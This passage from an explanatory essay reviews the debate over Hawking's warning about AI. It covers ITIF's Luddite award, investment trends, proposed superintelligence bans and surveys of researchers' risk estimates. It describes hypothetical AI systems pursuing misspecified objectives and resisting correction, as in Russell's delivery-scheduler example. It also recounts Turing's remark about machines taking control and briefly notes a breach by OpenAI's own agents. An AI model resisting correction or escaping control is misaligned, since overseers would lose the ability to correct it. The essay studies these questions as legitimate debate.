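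Russell and Tegmark also defended long-term safety research, which Atkinson had called premature. They replied that scientific questions are debatable by definition, and that AI researchers surveyed gave arrival dates ranging from "not very far off" to never. They made the same case for starting safety work early that Hawking had made on Reddit that October. They also reversed the funding argument, writing that without such research AI could suffer a failure of control like the stock market's "Flash Crash", and that the loss of public confidence would slow the field down. AI was already receiving more investment than ever, including a billion dollars for OpenAI, which Musk had just co-founded. Russell and Tegmark both had ties to the Future of Life Institute, so they were defending their own programme, but readers could check the facts they relied on.

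Gizmodo's writer accepted most of ITIF's list and objected only to the two AI entries. He thought the billions going into AI showed that Atkinson's worry was overstated, and defended the right to warn of dangers without "being branded a Luddite".

Andrew Maynard, who directed a risk laboratory at Arizona State University, made a broader argument in an article for The Conversation, republished by TechCentral. He cited a European Environment Agency report on products such as asbestos and PCBs that hurt people after early warnings were ignored. The report shows that ignoring warnings can do harm, a point ITIF's argument left out, but it can't show how often warnings prove false because it is a collection of warnings that came true. Maynard also thought Musk's response to his own fears was strange for a Luddite, since launching OpenAI would in effect speed up AI.

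Lewis Perelman attacked the award itself in *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post for the Association for Computing Machinery's *Ubiquity*. He compared it with the Golden Fleece Awards, which Senator William Proxmire gave from 1975 to 1988 to shame wasteful government spending. Those awards often went to publicly funded research, and Pixar co-founder Ed Catmull had argued that fear of such humiliation discouraged people from taking the risks that innovation needs. On this argument, ITIF was using a method that had already harmed the innovation it wanted to protect. Perelman shared some of ITIF's impatience with exaggerated fears, such as those about genetically modified food, but said the honest response was to point out the errors.

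Critics also thought ITIF had the Luddites wrong. Atkinson described Ned Ludd as wanting to smash looms and "halt industrial progress". Perelman replied that the machine-breakers had a realistic fear of losing their work. Loeb, in *Warding Off General Ludd*, had made a similar objection to the 2014 awards. He quoted the historian E. P. Thompson, who saw the conflict as one over employers' freedom to beat down wages and undermine craft standards, whether by machinery, factories or unrestricted competition. The critics' history is more accurate, but Atkinson's economic argument does not depend on it, since he could have made the same case without calling anyone a Luddite. If a Luddite is someone who asks who will be harmed by a new machine, though, the term partly fit Hawking and his co-authors in 2014, when they warned that AI might bring great economic dislocation.

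### What happened to the money

American politicians knew about the warnings but still asked for more AI research. In October, Mlot (2016) reported in *White House* that the Obama administration was aware of the fears and was calling for long-term investment and study of the ethical and security questions. At a Senate hearing on AI that autumn, Ted Cruz mentioned Skynet and asked whether Musk was right that developers might be "summoning the demon". The expert witnesses agreed that there was no imminent threat, according to CRA's *Senate Committee Examines the “Dawn of Artificial Intelligence”* (2016).

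Companies' worldwide investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Corsummit, summarising the report, puts the totals at $253 billion in 2024 and $581 billion in 2025, and says the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 30-fold since 2021. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work*, another summary, puts the growth in investment since 2013, the year before Hawking's first warning, at roughly 40-fold. These totals include company takeovers and share offerings, so they don't measure research spending, but no plausible correction would show a shortage of investment.

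There is also little sign that money was moving from enabling AI to controlling it in 2015. Russell and Tegmark could cite $10 million from Musk and $15 million from the Leverhulme foundation for work on keeping AI beneficial, while Soares had estimated spending on capabilities at billions a year.

The growth still does not show that the warnings did not reduce investment. If they had deterred one dollar in ten, investment in 2025 would have been about $646 billion without them, and a chart of the past decade would look much the same with either figure. AI had begun to work well enough to sell, and the resulting growth would hide a modest deterrent effect. The warnings may also have attracted money, since Musk's fears were one reason OpenAI existed. Measuring their effect would require comparing similar investors or governments that did and did not take them seriously. Corporate totals are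 also a poor guide to public research budgets, which were part of ITIF's worry. Atkinson was wrong if he meant that funding would dry up, but these figures cannot show whether it was lower than it would have been without the warnings.

### ITIF's position since 2016

ITIF's view hardened in 2016, though it later softened. In December 2015 Atkinson had called full autonomy "a debatable question". Six months later, in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, Atkinson (2016) wrote that human-level machines were unlikely and that people would be lucky to get one smart enough to make a sandwich. He argued that gains in chip speed were slowing and that progress outside *deep learning*, the training of large artificial neural networks, was modest. Slow progress elsewhere turned out not to matter much, because deep learning went on to produce today's systems. He also argued that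 people would keep control of any human-level machine because they would never build one unless it was largely safe. This assumes that builders can tell in advance whether it is safe. He wanted policymakers to address risks "if and when they arise", but he also asked for more public research on making AI safer.

*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeated ITIF's advice to wait for specific problems. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (June 2023) responded to a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and other prominent AI figures. In it, ITIF's David Moschella wrote that machines surpassing people in general intelligence "won't happen for a very long time, if ever". He said he had at first assumed the experts saw something he did not, but heard only familiar fears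 when he listened to their explanations.

That December, an ITIF analyst took a different line before a group of US senators. In *Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios*, Omaar (2023) compared the fear of AI with the old fear that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole and destroy the Earth. But she also said that experts disagreed and that policymakers, who could not know which side was right, would have to "contend with the potential risks" of human-level AI. She proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would test for such an AI and prepare a plan for its arrival.

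Daniel Castro, who had introduced the 2015 debate as ITIF's vice president, was its president by September 2026. In a statement opposing a proposed ban on superintelligence (ITIF 2026), he called many of the worst risks "speculative", as Atkinson might have, but he did not predict that such machines would be unlikely or a century away. Atkinson had counted money for controlling AI as a loss to the field, whereas Castro wanted Congress to strengthen safety research and testing while companies built more capable systems. He argued mainly that the ban would sacrifice AI's benefits and give China a strategic advantage.

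### Whether the proposed bans are the backlash ITIF feared

Castro was attacking *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would outlaw any system that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, including human-level AI as well as superintelligence. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain also has a bill to ban superintelligence.

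The proposed superintelligence ban looks like the backlash Atkinson predicted in June 2015. If Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) is right that the ban's definition of superintelligence covers AI already in use, it could even take away benefits people already have. So far, though, it is only a proposal. When Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September, Forkast noted, it had no bill number or list of cosponsors, and the G20 governments had just endorsed principles advising against new regulators for AI.

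It is also doubtful that warnings like Hawking's caused Sanders's proposed ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He sought it more than a decade after those warnings, when companies were admitting that they might not be able to control their own models. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act on the day he unveiled the bill. His new agency would have to remove dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks, and the July breach by OpenAI's own agents was still recent.

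In 2015, Russell and Tegmark had described this other route to a backlash, in which AI gets out of control somewhere and the public loses confidence. Years of talk about extinction probably made a ban easier to imagine, so Atkinson may have been partly right about the cause. But his remedy, for scientists to say less about the danger, would not have prevented the incidents.

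## Whether Hawking spoke for AI researchers

Hawking did not work in AI, and news outlets around the world carried his warning about it because he was famous. This objection is more serious than the jokes about *The Terminator*, which are easy to answer. People who built AI systems knew how badly those systems worked, and many were not afraid.

### The complaint that he was an outsider

Rodney Brooks, founding director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and co-founder of the Roomba maker iRobot, made the complaint most directly. Three weeks before Hawking's BBC interview, in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks blamed the alarm on high-profile people "who are in tech but not AI". At an event in July 2017, he named Hawking and the Astronomer Royal, Martin Rees. AIwire (2017) quotes him as saying, "They don't work in AI themselves,"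 and that people who do work in AI know how hard it is to get anything to work as a product. Robotics executives from Toyota and Amazon took his side at the same event, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had a related complaint about Musk. Futurism's *AI Researchers Disagree With Elon Musk’s Warnings About Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that Musk's "megaphone" was distorting the public debate. Hawking's audience was at least as large as Musk's.

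Brooks had good practical reasons for his view. He wrote that a Roomba circles a dirty patch until the dirt is gone but does not know that humans exist. A machine that meant people harm would need intentions and a deep understanding of people, and he thought both were probably centuries away. These reasons bear on whether machines will soon be malicious, but they offer little evidence about whether a machine could do harm while carrying out a task.

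Brooks also cited a finding that weakens his own appeal to expertise. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, and found no difference between experts' predictions and everyone else's. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". If he was right, working in AI had not made anyone's timeline more reliable, including his own forecast that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

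Hawking's lack of expertise was a good reason not to accept his conclusion on his word alone, but it does not identify a mistake in his reasoning. Whether AI researchers disagreed with him is a separate question, which a few quotations from well-known roboticists cannot settle because it depends on what thousands of people thought.

### Where the argument came from

The idea that machines might displace people is older than the field of AI. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in 1951 that once machines could think, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He thought this was remote, but almost certain to happen within a thousand years if it happened at all. *Mocking AI Panic*, a 2015 article, points out that Turing used Hawking's word, "superseded", in a 1951 radio broadcast. Samuel Butler had already used the word in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872 that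 Turing mentioned approvingly. Critics who likened Hawking's warning to fiction were therefore partly right about its origins.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, had raised the problem of machines' goals, which Hawking left out of the BBC remark. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that because machines can act faster than people can understand what they are doing, people may learn too late that they should have stopped them. People therefore had to check beforehand that the "purpose put into the machine" was what they really wanted. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have halted it six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine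 might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener had some evidence that machines could surpass their makers, because checkers programs were already beating the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of learning.

I. J. Good's views support Hawking only in part. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good described an intelligence explosion, which supports Hawking on the take-off. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and would not guess what principles they would use. But he wanted the first one built soon. The paper's abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

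Brooks could have answered that none of these three built AI for a living, but Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author in 2014, was not an outsider to the field. In August 2013 Russell organised and chaired a panel, "What If We Succeed?", at IJCAI, a major AI conference, in Beijing. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that the speakers argued about whether humanity ever really faces existential threats. The panel took place on a Friday afternoon, after the last papers, yet the hall was fuller than for many of the main lectures.

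Russell published his own version of the argument, *Of myths and moonshine*, on the website Edge on 14 November 2014, three days after Brooks's article and 18 days before the BBC interview. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces the core of the piece. An AI system chooses the actions that score best on its objective, the measure of success that its designers have given it. Human values are very hard to specify, so the objective may well leave out something that people care about. If a system can affect many things but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extremes.

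"You get exactly what you ask for, not what you want," Russell wrote. For example, if a program scheduled a firm's delivery vans and its objective counted only the parcels delivered, it would give the drivers no rest, because resting reduces deliveries.

A firm would normally notice this and correct the program. But the correction would reduce the number of parcels under the old way of counting, so a scheduler that could foresee it would have the same reason to resist as Russell's coffee machine, and might succeed if it were more capable than its owners.

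In another essay for Edge, Russell wrote that such a mismatch could lead to "perhaps even species-ending problems", which is as strong as anything Hawking told the BBC. But he was more hopeful than Hawking, because he thought machines could learn what people value from the enormous record of what people have done and written, and that companies that wanted to sell household robots would have to solve the problem anyway.

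In January 2025, AAAI gave Russell a $25,000 prize for his part in creating the field of AI safety. The announcement, AAAI (2025), credits Turing, Wiener and others with noticing the core problem, and describes it as likely to lead to an irreversible situation in which humanity's interests "no longer hold sway". In 2017, as the society's head, Kambhampati had called takeover scenarios "rather far-fetched". The award does not show that every member agrees with the argument, but it makes it hard to dismiss as a physicist's misunderstanding of AI.

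### The open letter of January 2015

Less than six weeks after the BBC interview, Hawking and many of the best-known people in AI signed the same open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the text as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), there were nearly 7,000, though they included filmmakers and health-care professionals. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of deep learning, signed it. So did the founders of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Thomas Dietterich, Eric Horvitz and Oren Etzioni.

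The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AI researchers endorsed, is much milder than Hawking's warning about "the end of the human race". It recommends research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable. Its closest phrase to Hawking's fear is "potential pitfalls", and it does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Its central demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which even someone who expected no catastrophe could support.

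Several signatories did not share Hawking's fear. Horvitz had already signed the letter when he told Fortune (2015) that people would not lose control of AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects later estimates of the chance of disaster, including 10 to 20% from Hinton and less than 0.01% from LeCun. Both men had signed the letter, and their estimates differ by a factor of at least a thousand, though the definitions of disaster vary. Russell and Tegmark could fairly tell ITIF that researchers supported their agenda, but it is not clear from the signatures how many shared Hawking's view of the danger.

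*AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a blog post written to answer an opposing list, named prestigious researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence. The list proved that such researchers existed, but it could not show whether they were typical, because the blogger had included only people who had made such statements.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Etzioni surveyed AI researchers to try to find out whether Hawking spoke for them. He was objecting to the influence of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and to Bostrom's use of expert surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom had sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013.

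In March 2016 AAAI sent Etzioni's own survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, then asked one question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives 80 replies, a response rate of 41%, and the following shares. The numbers of people are calculated from the percentages.

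| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the result in MIT Technology Review that September. The headline was that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He added the bottom two rows to get 74 of the 80 fellows, or 92.5%, who did not expect superintelligence within 25 years, a timeline he called "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

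Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that the headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable. They had added the top three rows, which gives 60 of the 80. Both sums are correct, because the 54 people who answered "in more than 25 years" belong in each. "Inevitable" is too strong, since a person can expect something without thinking it certain, but the table shows that most respondents expected superintelligence eventually and few expected it soon.

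Etzioni's survey result is not evidence about danger, because he did not ask about it. Russell was one of the 54, and was surprised that his answer was used as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Dafoe wrote that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's question was more relevant than Etzioni's, though it counted merely bad outcomes together with existential catastrophe.

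Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said scientists should judge statements about risk by data. He called his data unique but did not address the criticism that his poll had never asked about a threat. His disagreement with Hawking was narrower than the headline implied. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" over 50 or 100 years, and Hawking had told Reddit users he was worried about the distant future.

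### Surveys that asked about the danger

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. In response to one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

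Hawking said that full AI "could" end the human race. A researcher who puts the chance at 5% agrees with that but would reject the idea that extinction is the likely result, and 68% of the sample thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Respondents were just as divided on a take-off. One argument holds that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. Respondents broadly supported giving research on AI's risks a higher priority, as Hawking had asked, and this was their clearest agreement with him.

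These figures depend on who answers and how the question is worded. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date moved to 2116 when they were asked about automating every occupation, although the two events sound nearly the same. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the response rate at 15% and suspected that unworried researchers had not opened the survey. Grace and her colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates, which is some reassurance, but they could not know the opinions of people who never replied. Selection can matter a lot. Before a Harvard event on the subject began, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60%.

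A team at University College London thought that asking researchers for a probability treats them as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 replies from the summer of 2024. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, the subject of Russell's argument.

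Karanam, a member of the team, wrote an article about the survey headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The survey question can't support that conclusion, because someone may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The result does show that Hawking's main fear was not the respondents' main fear. However, the final sample included only about 4% of those invited, so non-response is a larger problem than in the AI Impacts survey.

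Other recent surveys don't establish how many researchers agree with Hawking. O'Donovan and his co-authors cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits, almost twice the share among the public. This resembles the "best or worst thing" view of AI in Hawking's speeches, though the risks were not necessarily existential. They also cite a poll of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

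*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts over three rounds of questions in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so the finding is weak evidence about human extinction. None of these surveys includes estimates of the chance of extinction that researchers made after the advances of 2026.

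### The 2023 statement and the researchers who reject it

The clearest support for Hawking from within the field came five years after his death. In May 2023 Hinton and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the 2015 letter, it mentions extinction, the outcome Hawking had warned of, though it gives no probability. Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

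LeCun has the same credentials and rejects the fear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives his estimate of the risk as effectively zero. The scenario that matches his view in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) is called "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". Like Atkinson's 2016 argument for ITIF, this scenario assumes that builders can tell in advance whether a system is safe.

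Brooks also remains unimpressed by current language models. In the interview *The Myth Buster*, he says they "don't know what's true" and only know which words go together. This is hard to reconcile with systems that now prove long-standing mathematical conjectures, but he is judging what the models understand, not estimating the chance of extinction.

The 2025 survey on why experts disagree found that many machine learning experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas. Its respondents fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone skilled at building AI may therefore not know the argument about its dangers, which weakens Brooks's objection. But the survey cannot show that exposure changes minds, because people who already find the argument convincing are more likely to read about it. Unfamiliarity with the argument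 is also unlikely to explain why Hinton and LeCun disagree, since both have taken public positions on the question.
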